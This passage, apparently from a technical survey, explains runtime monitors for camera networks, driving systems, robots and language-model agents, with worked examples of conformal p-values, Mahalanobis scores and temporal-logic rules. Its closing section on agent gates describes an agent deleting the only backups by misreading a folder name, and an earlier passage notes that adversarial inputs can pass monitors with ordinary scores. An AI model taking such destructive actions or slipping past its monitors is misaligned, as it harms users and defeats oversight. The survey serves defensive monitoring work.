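The simplest input monitors use ordinary image processing to compare the noise and brightness of each picture with those of normal pictures. This detects defective pixels, bad light or water drops on the lens. Ferreira and colleagues point out that these monitors are weak on new kinds of object and on familiar objects in odd positions. A sharp, well-lit picture of an overturned truck, for example, has normal noise and brightness.

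An autoencoder can detect images that differ from the monitored network's training data. It is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Engineers train it on the same images as the monitored network, so it learns to rebuild those well and usually does worse on others. The score is the reconstruction error ‖z − z′‖², the sum of the squared pixel differences between the image z and the rebuilt version z′. Heavy rain raises this error if the training images showed only drizzle.

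A large reconstruction error does not necessarily mean that the learned component is wrong. In a driving simulation in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020), the autoencoder could not reconstruct a speed-limit sign, and the monitor briefly rated ordinary images as unusual. The sign was irrelevant to the monitored network, which only had to estimate the distance to the car ahead. In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos suggests multiplying the error by a saliency map, which shows how strongly each part of the image influences the network's output. A poorly reconstructed roadside sign would then have little effect on the monitor's rating.

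The autoencoder may also accurately reconstruct an image that the monitored network gets wrong, since two networks trained on the same images may learn different features. Ferreira and colleagues therefore consider input monitors effective mainly where the permitted operating conditions are clearly defined and the network is reliable under those conditions.

### The network's internal activity

A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later layers respond to what the image contains. A monitor can store the activations from the training images and check whether a new image produces similar ones.

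Some monitors record only which neurons are active and which are at zero, and flag any on-off pattern that did not occur in training. This takes little memory. Outside-the-Box keeps the smallest box that contains the activations of the training images in each category, and flags images that fall outside it. One stray training image can make such a box much too large. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) examined a network that misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, many of which lay far from the rest of their category. Leaving misclassified images out of the boxes raised the share of errors the monitor caught from 75 to 77 per cent on average, and about 68 per cent of its alarms were still justified.

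Other monitors measure distance. If a is the list of activations for a new image, μ the average over the training images and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations normally vary together, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ).

Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation relative to the usual variation. Suppose two neurons vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A deviation of 5 then adds 0.25 to D² for the first neuron and 25 for the second.

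Because these monitors examine the network itself, they can react to changes that affect it and ignore others. But if the network does not respond to the overturned truck, its activations may match those for an empty lane, and the distance would stay small. Designers must also choose which layer to monitor. Ferreira and colleagues report that the best layer and method differ from one dataset to the next, and that researchers have not agreed on guidelines.

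*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) identifies the internal features on which the landing network's estimate depends. A monitor discards the estimate if these features are absent during an approach, even if the image looks valid and the output seems confident. Guidance from EASA, the European aviation safety agency, lists this internal representation as a monitoring target, along with the input and output.

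### The output

For networks that sort images into categories, the cheapest monitor uses the network's own confidence. The last layer gives each category i a score sᵢ, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

The monitor flags the answer if the largest pᵢ is too low. This catches many borderline cases, but networks often give a wrong answer a high probability. If a dog produces scores of 8 for "pedestrian", 3 for "car" and 2 for "truck", softmax gives "pedestrian" a probability of 99 per cent, because the probabilities must add up to 1 over the categories the network was trained on. Designers can estimate the uncertainty better by running several differently trained networks, or one network several times with small random changes, and measuring how much the answers differ, but this multiplies the computing time.

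A monitor can also check whether successive outputs are consistent. A vehicle should not appear, vanish and reappear within half a second, so flickering suggests that the network is missing it in some frames. Temporal logic can state many such expectations as formal rules. A consistency check would catch a truck that the network detects only in every third frame, but not one that it misses in every frame, because those outputs are consistent with each other.

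### Other sensors

The laser check in the truck example tests the learned component against another sensor by comparing the free space implied by the object list with the free space the scanner measures. Ferreira and colleagues describe systems that similarly compare a network's labelled image with laser points, and one that runs the same detector on a second camera's images and treats disagreements as possible missed objects. Checks against other sensors are powerful for geometric questions but of little use for purely semantic ones, such as whether an object at the kerb is a child or a litter bin.

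### From a score to an alarm

A reconstruction error of 340 means nothing by itself, and designers often choose thresholds by intuition or trial and error. Conformal anomaly detection replaces this guesswork with a statistical rule that works for any of these scores. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the standard inductive version, in which engineers do most of the work before operation:

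1. They split the normal data into a training set and a calibration set of n images.
2. They use only the training set to build the scoring method, and then leave it unchanged.
3. They compute the scores s₁, …, sₙ of the calibration images.
4. During operation, the monitor computes the score s of each new image and its p-value, p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as s) / (n + 1).
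5. It raises an alarm if p is at or below the chosen threshold.

With n = 99 and a threshold of 1 per cent, the monitor raises the alarm exactly when the new image looks stranger than all 99 calibration images. In that case no calibration score is at least as large as the new one, so p = 1/100 = 0.01. If four calibration scores are at least as large, p = 5/100 = 0.05 and there is no alarm.

The false-alarm rate follows from one assumption, exchangeability, which means that if the new image is normal, the 100 scores are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Each score is then equally likely to be the largest, so the new one exceeds all the others with probability at most 1 in 100. By the same reasoning, a normal image gets a p-value of t or less with probability at most t, for any threshold t. This holds regardless of how the score works or how the images are distributed.

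The 1 in the numerator counts the new image itself. Cai and Koutsoukos use an older formula that omits it and divides the number of larger scores by n. With 49 calibration images, a normal image has the highest score one time in 50. The older formula then gives p = 0, which raises an alarm at any threshold, so the false-alarm rate at a nominal 1 per cent threshold is 2 per cent. The corrected formula gives p = 0.02, which raises no alarm at that threshold. At 1 per cent, it cannot raise an alarm with fewer than 99 calibration images.

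The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed faults. A score drawn at random also satisfies it, raising alarms for 1 per cent of normal images and only 1 per cent of overturned trucks. The guarantee also holds only on average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected. With a single set of 99 images, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 2 per cent with probability 0.98⁹⁹, or about 1 in 7. Stricter versions correct for this but detect fewer faults.

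A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per image is far too high for a camera that delivers ten images a second, since it means a false alarm every ten seconds on average. One remedy is to accumulate evidence over several images. The power martingale starts at 1 and, in one common setting, multiplies its value by 1/(2√p) for each new image. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. For normal images the average factor is 1, so the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1 per cent. At the start of a drive, three images in a row with p = 0.01 would be enough to pass 100, since 5³ = 125. The value has usually shrunk later in the drive, so some versions restart regularly to stay sensitive.

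This calculation requires each p-value to be valid whatever the earlier ones were. P-values from successive camera frames do not meet that condition, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are almost the same, so a single harmless road sign can produce a series of small p-values.

Cai and Koutsoukos tested a monitor that combined the reconstruction error with p-values and martingales in a simulated emergency braking system. The simulated car started about 100 metres from a stopped car at 90 to 100 km/h, and a network estimated the distance between them from camera images. The training images contained light rain at most. In one run with heavier rain, the error in the estimated distance grew from the usual half a metre to almost 11 metres, and the car crashed. The monitor raised at most two false alarms in 108 runs with familiar weather and detected all 92 runs with heavier rain.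 On average, it reacted 0.9 to 1 second after the rain exceeded the training range. At its initial speed, the car travels about 25 metres in that time.

The low number of false alarms is an experimental result and does not follow from the conformal guarantee. The monitor computed several p-values from different reconstructions of the same image. These are not independent evidence, because an odd sign affects all of them. Cai and Koutsoukos then added a stage that keeps a running total based on the martingale values of successive images and raises an alarm only when the total passes a threshold. They searched for settings that gave an acceptable delay. The check took 37 milliseconds with ten reconstructions per image but 75 with twenty, which is longer than the 50 milliseconds between images. An alternative network that maps each image to a point and measures its distance from a fixed centre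 needed only about 2 milliseconds and performed about as well.

### When calibration no longer fits

Suppose all the calibration images come from bright days, and the car is now driving at dusk. The network still works well, but dusk raises the reconstruction error, so 20 per cent of ordinary images score higher than every calibration image. The scores are no longer exchangeable, because the newest is more likely than the others to be the largest. The false-alarm rate rises from 1 per cent to 20 per cent, even though the formula and threshold have not changed.

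If the engineers know how conditions have changed, they can reweight the calibration scores. When dusk images make up a tenth of the calibration set but half of what the car encounters, each dusk image gets a weight of 5 and each daytime image a weight of 0.56. The p-value then uses sums of weights instead of counts. Hennhöfer and colleagues stress that this works only where the old and new conditions overlap. No weighting can correct for snow if the calibration set contains none. In practice the weights are estimates, so the guarantee becomes approximate.

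Attacks are harder to detect, because an attacker can search for an image that misleads the network but still gets an ordinary score. If the score lies in the middle of the calibration scores, p is about 0.5 and the monitor raises no alarm. This does not violate the guarantee, which covers only normal images. Other conformal methods do lose their guarantee under attack. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) examines one that gives a set of possible labels for computer network traffic, designed to contain the correct label with probability 1 − α. The set includes every label whose score is at most q, a threshold calibrated on clean data. An attack raises the correct label's score, so the actual probability becomes the share of manipulated inputs for which that score is still at most q. This share can fall to any level below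 1 − α, including zero.

Unremarkable p-values do not prove that conditions are unchanged. A score based on average brightness, for example, would give the same p-values if someone mounted the camera upside down. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that even with a score that is ideal for prediction, the data can change drastically while the p-values look normal.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

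Cai and Koutsoukos also tested their monitor on a self-driving network that an attacker tries to mislead with black lines painted on the road. The monitor raised an alarm in all 105 simulated runs, but the car crashed in only 69 of them. The other 36 alarms were correct if the monitor is meant to detect strange images, but false if it is meant to detect that the network is about to go wrong.

Guérin and colleagues, like Ferreira and colleagues in their survey, argue that a monitor should target only the network's errors. Let f(x) be the network's answer for an image x and Ω(x) the right answer. An ideal monitor accepts x if f(x) = Ω(x) and rejects it otherwise. They call the rejected images out-of-model-scope and distinguish them from out-of-distribution images, which are unlike the training data. (The work on landing systems uses "out-of-model-scope" differently, for images that lack the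 necessary internal features.) Two photographs from Guérin and colleagues' experiments show the difference. One is a photograph of a cat, made so bright that the network had surely seen nothing like it in training, but the network still recognised the cat. The other is an unaltered photograph of a frog from the standard test set for the training data, which the network misclassified. A perfect out-of-distribution detector would therefore be wrong about both, rejecting the cat and accepting the frog.

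They also doubt that anyone can say precisely which images are unfamiliar. At the original brightness, their network classified 94 per cent of the test images correctly. As they increased the brightness in steps, accuracy fell to 80, 55 and 38 per cent, with no clear point at which the images became unfamiliar.

Their main experiment simulated a perfect novelty detector, one that never confuses familiar and unfamiliar images, and tested it with two network designs on 27 mixtures of normal and altered or foreign images. Even when the unfamiliar images showed entirely new categories, the detector typically missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors, all of them on familiar images. When the images had changed brightness, blur or adversarial changes, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. When they compared six real monitors, the ranking depended on whether the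 monitors were scored on detecting unfamiliar images or errors. The monitor that does best on a novelty benchmark may therefore not be the best at detecting errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) treats it as an important refinement of novelty detection for aircraft that land by camera.

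This is a convincing argument about how to evaluate monitors, but novelty detection still has two uses. First, it can catch errors on objects from categories that the network does not know. The network cannot be right about these objects, so every correct novelty alarm is also a correct error alarm, an exception that Guérin and colleagues concede. Second, it can warn that the car has left the conditions in which the network was tested, even if its outputs are still correct. Researchers need images with known answers to count errors, and they cannot have these for conditions that nobody has thought of collecting, but a novelty alarm does not require known answers. Slowing down may be a reasonable response to such a warning, but an emergency stop would not be.

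### Predicting collisions from the system's own signals

A wrong output doesn't always endanger the car. In an example from Ferreira and colleagues, mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change how the car drives. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) therefore trains a monitor to predict collisions directly. The monitor reads the messages that pass between the parts of a driving system: the detected objects, their predicted paths, the planned route, and the steering and braking commands. A small network encodes each type of message, a second stage combines them, and a third tracks changes over the last ten frames. The monitor then outputs a risk score for a collision within the next three seconds. It has only about 35,000 parameters and takes 6 milliseconds to run on an ordinary processor.

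Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator, in highway traffic with vehicles cutting in and at a junction without protected turns. They set the threshold to flag about 5 per cent of harmless frames. At that setting, the monitor flagged 47 per cent of the dangerous frames on the highway, against 32 per cent for the best alternative, a set of formulas for safe distances. At the junction it flagged 76 per cent, against 53 per cent for SelfOracle, which uses reconstruction errors. On the highway, however, only about one flagged frame in five was followed by a collision within three seconds.

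A monitor that brakes on a single flagged frame would brake too readily, so Cheng and colleagues also tried requiring several flagged frames in a row. With one frame, SelfOracle detected 97 per cent of highway collisions and their monitor detected 81 per cent. With ten in a row, SelfOracle detected only 12 per cent and their monitor 35 per cent. When they required three, the warnings came on average 2.3 seconds before the collision on the highway and 2.5 seconds at the junction. The car in the truck example needs 43.3 metres to stop, which it covers in just under 2.2 seconds at 20 m/s. An average warning time of 2.3 seconds would barely be enough, and these averages leave out the collisions that the monitor missed.

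The "Evo" in the name refers to how the monitor improves. A search program varies the simulated traffic, looks for situations in which the monitor is wrong, and adds them to the monitor's training data. On the highway, this raised the share of dangerous frames detected from 47 to 54 per cent at the same threshold setting, and at the junction from 76 to 78 per cent. The monitor does not change after deployment.

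This approach could fail in the case of the overturned truck because the monitor receives the list of detected objects, not the camera image or the laser scan. If the truck is missing from the list, it is also missing from the predicted paths and the plan, so all the signals indicate that the lane is clear. The monitor can learn that certain combinations of signals tend to precede a crash, including some that result from perception errors, but it has no independent evidence of what is on the road.

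### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models are large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mushroom on the plate", and produce the movements of a robot arm. A wrong movement is hard to define because the arm can pick up a mushroom in many ways, so researchers try to predict whether the whole task will fail.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) detects failures without requiring examples of them. It measures the Mahalanobis distance of the model's last-layer activations from those in its training data. It also compares successive plans, which overlap because the robot plans several movements at once and makes a new plan before finishing the old one. Large differences where the plans overlap indicate erratic behaviour. Like checks for flickering objects, this comparison misses consistent errors, such as a robot steadily reaching for the wrong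 bowl.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, use failed attempts to train a monitor called VLA-TuG. This small network reads the vision-language-action model's internal activations at every step and outputs a failure score. Most earlier methods learned from whole failed attempts, including the part after the mistake. Podolinsky and colleagues cut each attempt off at the moment of failure, so the monitor has to learn what precedes a mistake rather than what follows it, such as a dropped bowl. They trained and tested it on 3,180 recorded attempts, mostly in simulation. Gemini, a commercial AI model, identified the moment of failure from the videos, so any errors it made affect both the training and the results.

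The table compares some of the monitors in one set of simulations. The scores combine the share of failures detected in time with the false-alarm rate, for false-alarm rates up to 40 per cent. A perfect monitor would score 100, and one that flagged successful attempts as often as it flagged failing ones in time would score 20.

| Monitor | What it uses | Familiar tasks | New skills |
|---|---|---|---|
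| VLA-TuG | Internal activations, learned from the time before failure | 67.8 | 39.0 |
| SAFE-LSTM | Internal activations, learned from whole attempts | 62.5 | 30.1 |
| Mahalanobis | Distance of activations from failed and successful steps | 71.2 | 15.9 |
| FailureSpot | Consistency of actions | 30.4 | 19.6 |
| STAC | Consistency of actions | 24.6 | 21.5 |

The distance measure ranks first on familiar tasks but last on new skills, where it is worse than useless. It seems to recognise particular failures it has seen before. VLA-TuG does better on new skills, but its score of 39 is still low. On a real robot with an unfamiliar task, it scored only 25.8, barely above SAFE-LSTM's 25.1.

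Podolinsky and colleagues repeated the same experiments 14 times with different divisions of the data. On familiar tasks, a standard conformal method met its false-alarm target in 57 to 71 per cent of the repetitions. This is compatible with the theory, which guarantees the target only on average over calibration sets. On new tasks, which are not exchangeable with the calibration data, the method met the target in at most 21 per cent. VLA-TuG uses a stricter procedure that limits both false alarms and late or missed detections, and gives no threshold if the data cannot support those limits. It gave none in 4 to 7 of the 14 repetitions. In the others, both limits held every time on familiar tasks, but on new tasks the false-alarm limit held in only 40 to 86 per cent of cases, depending on the target. It is useful to learn before deployment that the data cannot support a threshold, and having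 none is probably safer than using one that does not keep errors within the stated limits.

### Language models as monitors

None of the methods above uses general knowledge of the world, and some driving errors are hard to recognise without it. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) gives the example of a full moon that a car could mistake for a traffic light. Each object in the image is familiar, and only their combination is odd. Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, are trained on large collections of images and text, so they may contain knowledge of moons and overturned trucks.

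The designs differ mainly in what the model receives. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a language model reads a written description of the scene and answers "Normal" or "Anomaly" with a confidence score. If the description omits a truck, the model cannot detect it, just as it could not detect a truck missing from an object list. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives short video sequences directly to a vision-language model with seven billion parameters and restricts its answer to the same two words. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* found that simply asking such models is unreliable and often requires expensive commercial ones. It proposes having people check a large model's answers and then using the checked answers to train a smaller model.

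A strange scene does not mean that the car is doing anything wrong. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) test whether the car's behaviour suits the scene. Their model receives a video that ends before the outcome and outputs what the car should do, such as brake. A fixed rule then compares this with how the car moved. On 235 synthetic clips, the method judged 83 per cent correctly, against 74.5 per cent for a model that judged the video directly. It detected more of the inappropriate actions than that model did (77 per cent against 54), but also wrongly flagged more of the appropriate ones (12 per cent against 7).

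These numbers are not nearly good enough for a monitor that can trigger the brakes. The monitor would miss almost a quarter of the wrong actions, and most of its alarms would be false because almost all actions in real driving are appropriate. It also cannot make the comparison with the car's actual movement until the car has acted or failed to act, so in the truck example it would have to wait to see whether the car brakes.

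Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose using large pretrained models only as assistants, with an independent check on their output wherever correctness can be formally specified. A laser scanner can provide that check for "the lane is clear for 80 metres", which has a formal specification. Nobody has such a specification for "this scene is odd", so an alarm of that kind is better suited to slowing the car down or calling a remote operator than to replacing the laser check.

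## Checking the whole system against explicit rules

A monitor can check the whole system's behaviour against explicit rules, such as keeping a minimum distance or braking in time. This can catch errors that a monitor checking only the camera network's output would miss, such as the planner driving too close to a vehicle that the network detected correctly. The monitor does not need to identify which component went wrong. But it usually cannot react until the error has begun to affect the car's behaviour, and it only detects violations of rules that somebody thought to write.

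### Traces, rules and robustness

The monitor works on a trace, a time-stamped record of measured quantities such as the car's speed, its braking and the gap to the nearest obstacle. Engineers often write the rules in temporal logic, which adds expressions such as "always" and "at some point within the next half second" to ordinary logic. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, present a tool that turns such rules into monitors for robots and vehicles. One rule for the car might be that whenever the gap is under 40 metres, braking starts within 0.5 seconds. Let g be the gap in metres and b the braking in m/s², and let 1 m/s² or more count as braking. The rule is then

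always (g < 40 ⇒ within 0.5 s, b ≥ 1).

Besides a yes-or-no verdict, the monitor can compute a robustness value, which is positive if the trace satisfies the rule and negative if the trace breaks it. The size of the value shows by how much. In an example from Yamaguchi and colleagues, a signal has to stay at or below 1.1. A trace that peaks at 1.052 has a robustness of 0.048, and one that peaks at 1.298 has −0.198.

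In longer rules, "or" and "at some point" take the largest of the values they combine, and "and" and "always" take the smallest. "If the gap is under 40 metres, the car brakes" means the same as "the gap is at least 40 metres, or the car brakes". The value at time t is therefore

r(t) = max(g(t) − 40, B(t) − 1),

where B(t) is the strongest braking between t and t + 0.5 s. The robustness of the whole trace is the smallest r(t). Suppose the car approaches the truck at 20 m/s and the monitor takes a sample every 0.25 seconds. In run A the car starts braking at 1.00 s, and in run B only at 1.25 s.

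| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Braking in run A (m/s²) | Braking in run B (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 27 | 3 | 0 |

At 0.00 s the gap is 7 metres above the limit, so r = 7 in both runs, and at 0.25 s r = 2. At 0.50 s the gap is 3 metres too small, so the car has to brake by 1.00 s. Run A gives r = max(−3, 3 − 1) = 2 and satisfies the rule. Run B gives r = max(−3, 0 − 1) = −1 and breaks it. (These values mix metres with m/s², so engineers would have to scale the quantities before reading much into their size.)

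At 0.75 s the monitor cannot yet distinguish the two runs. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) handles unfinished traces by computing an interval that contains every value the rule could still take. If the car can brake at up to 6 m/s², the interval for r(0.50) then runs from −1 to 5, and a quarter of a second later it shrinks to a single number. A violation is certain only when the whole interval lies below zero. The tool of Yamaguchi and colleagues instead rewrites the rule so that it refers only to the past. Under the rewritten rule, if the gap was under 40 metres half a second ago, the car must have braked since. With either method, the car travels another 10 metres before the monitor can report the violation.

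If the monitor takes the gap from the object list, which omits the truck, the trace satisfies the rule only vacuously, because the rule was never tested. One variant of the logic in the same tool separates inputs from outputs and gives such traces infinite output robustness, which helps testers find runs that never exercised the rule. This does not help on the road, because an empty lane and an undetected truck produce the same trace unless the monitor takes the gap from the laser scanner.

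### R2U2 and the runway centreline

NASA researchers have placed a monitor of this kind, R2U2, beside a neural network that keeps an uncrewed aircraft on the runway centreline while it taxis. They studied the design in a flight simulator (He and Schumann, 2024, *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*). The network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the runway. A simple controller steers using these estimates. Once a second, R2U2 reads the estimates along with speed, time of day, image brightness and other signals, and evaluates about thirty rules. If the network breaks a rule that matters for safety or performance, a switch can substitute another component for it, as in Simplex.

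Under one rule, an aircraft near the right edge of the runway may not point to the right for more than ten seconds in a row. In effect, the monitor counts the seconds for which both conditions hold and resets to zero when either ends. Most of the rules tolerate short lapses in this way so that a single bad reading does not cause a false alarm. Other rules require that the network's estimates neither freeze nor jump around, and that the camera image is not too foggy.

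He and Schumann took many thresholds from a program that ran the simulated aircraft down the runway under varied conditions and searched for the boundary between success and failure. They found that the network effectively stopped working in the afternoon. Its training images were all taken at 9 a.m., and after 2 p.m. the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway. One rule therefore allows the system to operate only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. They also found that dirt on certain parts of the lens disturbed one network badly but had much less effect on a second, generally weaker network. If dirt appears there, R2U2 switches to the second network, and it uses the fallback only when neither network is suitable.

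The ten-second rule has a weakness because it relies on the network's own estimate of the aircraft's position. A network that places the aircraft on the left when it is really on the right would satisfy the rule even while steering it onto the grass. R2U2 also receives satellite navigation data, which could expose such an error, although the designers do not treat those data as verified.

### Changing commands instead of reporting violations

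Runtime enforcement changes or blocks commands to keep the system from breaking a rule, whereas a passive monitor only reports the violation. The safety filters described earlier do this by adjusting a steering or braking command. The enforcer in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) edits a sequence of separate commands, such as "accelerate", "cruise" and "brake", which a faulty cruise control issues once a second.

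In their example, the car has to stay more than 10 metres behind another car that drives at a steady 50 km/h, so the enforcer allows acceleration only when the distance is at least 100 metres. The controller first sends "accelerate" at 1.0 s, when the distance is slightly too small, and the enforcer delays the command until 1.29 s. At 5.22 s the distance falls below 100 metres between two commands, so the enforcer inserts "cruise". At 9 s the controller sends "accelerate" again with the distance at 79 metres, and the enforcer suppresses the command, then inserts "decelerate" at 10.67 s. Without these changes, the distance would have fallen below 10 metres.

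Sarwar and colleagues require an enforcer to be sound (its output always satisfies the rule) and transparent (it does not change acceptable commands). For some rules, no such enforcer can exist. A car that is 11 metres away and closing at 20 m/s still satisfies "stay more than 10 metres behind", but it has already left the recoverable set. An enforceable rule must leave at least one acceptable command in every state it allows, which is the purpose of the 100-metre limit.

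### Driving safely and still failing the mission

Rules about distance and braking do not cover everything people want from a vehicle. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car a mission to pass certain checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and reach its goal before its fuel budget ran out. They then injected faults into the high-level commands so that the car skipped a checkpoint, entered a restricted region or took a route that used too much of the budget, none of which necessarily causes a collision.

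Tsai and Hariri's monitor tests each command before the car executes it. It simulates the next few steps and checks at each one whether the car would keep its distance from other vehicles and the road edge, and whether it could still complete the mission. If either check fails, a fallback takes over, follows the lane and slows the car down. Tsai and Hariri ran each monitor 108 times with the same faults and traffic.

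| Monitor | Mission success | Mission faults detected | Fallback actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 0.44 | 0.00 | 1.4 |
| Mission rules, current state only | 0.44 | 0.41 | 30.3 |
| Driving safety and mission, predicted ahead | 0.73 | 0.59 | 5.4 |

The second row shows zero because a monitor with no information about checkpoints cannot detect that the car has skipped one. The monitor in the third row had the right rules and detected 41 per cent of the faults, but it did not improve mission success because it often intervened too late to save the mission. The number of steps the monitor looked ahead mattered for the same reason. With one step, it intervened almost 17 times per run and 52 per cent of missions succeeded. With four steps, it intervened about five times and 72 per cent succeeded. Looking more than four steps ahead brought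 almost no further improvement.

The planner in these runs followed fixed rules. In a smaller test, a pretrained neural network issued the commands, and the success rate rose from 0.28 to 0.75 with the new monitor. With a monitor that checked only driving safety, the rate was 0.25.

In the main experiment, 30 missions still failed under the new monitor. The fallback had acted in all 30, and in 24 of them the car broke a driving-safety limit. Only nine involved late or missing detection. A fallback that slows the car in dense traffic cannot return it to a missed checkpoint. To recover from that, the system would have to plan a new route or adapt its goals to what it can still achieve.

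### Checking a probabilistic proof during operation

Some rules hold only on average. Suppose a robot climbing towards a target sometimes slips back. Engineers may still be able to prove that its expected distance from the target falls with every step, and hence that it will almost surely arrive. A function that falls on average in this way is called a supermartingale certificate, and it is the probabilistic counterpart of the Lyapunov functions used in Simplex. The proof relies on a model of the hill, so it may not hold if the real hill is more slippery than the model assumes.

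Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, check during operation whether such a certificate still holds. In their model of the robot, a step goes forward with probability 3/4 and back with probability 1/4. A single slip is no evidence against this, so the monitor accumulates evidence in the form of bets. It starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes a fraction λ of it on each step. A slip multiplies the wealth by 1 + 0.75λ and a step forward multiplies it by 1 − 0.25λ. With λ = 0.5, the factors are 1.375 and 0.875. If the model is right, the average factor is

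0.25 × 1.375 + 0.75 × 0.875 = 1,

so the bets gain nothing on average. In that case, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A monitor that raises the alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the robot runs. If half of the steps are slips, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 32 steps.

This monitor works on the same principle as the power martingale for camera images, but it doesn't need p-values. Each bet only has to be fair given the robot's past, and it is fair as long as the certificate holds.

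As in conformal detection, the bound covers only false alarms. In one simulation, Giacobbe and colleagues weakened a controller by 5 per cent, which invalidated the certificate throughout every run. Each version of the monitor still raised an alarm in fewer than half of the 50 runs. When they weakened the controller by 20 per cent, every version raised an alarm in all 50. If a certificate fails only in some states, choosing the stakes according to earlier observations in similar states helps. In a simulated building that lost 8 per cent of its heating, a monitor that did this detected the problem in every run, while one that weighted all past observations equally never did. But detection took a median of 3,043 observations, so the method suits gradual changes such as wear much better than an obstacle on the road. An alarm also means only that the proof no longer applies. For example, a robot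 that slips on 40 per cent of its steps violates the certificate but still gets closer to its target on average.

### Gates for language-model agents

Language models now operate software, and sometimes robots, by issuing one command after another. A gate between the model and its tools can check each command before it takes effect. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) writes rules for such gates in three parts: an event that triggers the rule, a condition to check and an action to enforce. One rule applies whenever a household robot is about to pour something, and stops the robot if the target is not on a list of objects that may get wet, such as houseplants. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79 per cent of the dangerous instructions in a category, and with them it carried out none in any of the ten categories. The share of harmless tasks it completed fell from 59 to 54 per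 cent.

Other rules govern the order of commands, and according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), temporal logic has become the dominant language for them. In an example from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a customer-service agent may open an order only after confirming that the customer owns it. A solver adds each proposed command to the trace so far and checks whether the result still satisfies every rule. If it doesn't, the model has to propose another. This raised compliance from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5, and both models also completed slightly more tasks.

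A program can look up whether the agent has confirmed an identity, but not whether it has greeted a customer warmly. To check rules that involve events of the second kind, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, use a language model to label each event, for instance as a warm greeting or a confirmed payment, and temporal logic to check the order of the labels. This detected violations better than asking a language model to judge the whole record, because language models become less accurate when the relevant events are far apart. However, the logic cannot correct a wrong label. If the model labels a promise to pay as a payment, the monitor will treat the goods as cleared to leave the warehouse before the customer has paid.

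Some violations depend on both meaning and order. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that organises medical evacuation flights. The agent requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list and sends the aircraft across. Each command is permissible in itself, but the free text of the cargo list mentions ammunition, which an aircraft under that marking must not carry. The paper's monitor combines separate checks of place, order and text. In simulations, it blocked every attack, whereas any one or two of the checks let a substantial share through. Its verdicts can be definite or presumptive, so a text classifier's guess never counts as a definite refusal.

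In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) address commands that no suitable rule covers. In their example, an agent that needs disk space misunderstands the name of a folder called "active", deletes it and destroys the only usable backups. An ordinary rule engine allows the command because it is well formed and the agent has permission to delete files. He and Yu instead have a panel of different language models vote on each command. In their tests, the share of unsafe commands that passed fell from 18.5 per cent with a single model to 0.3 per cent with the panel. The median check took between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk. A car at 20 m/s travels 29 to 82 metres in that time. The panel's vote also doesn't prove that a command is safe, and models with similar training can make the same mistake.

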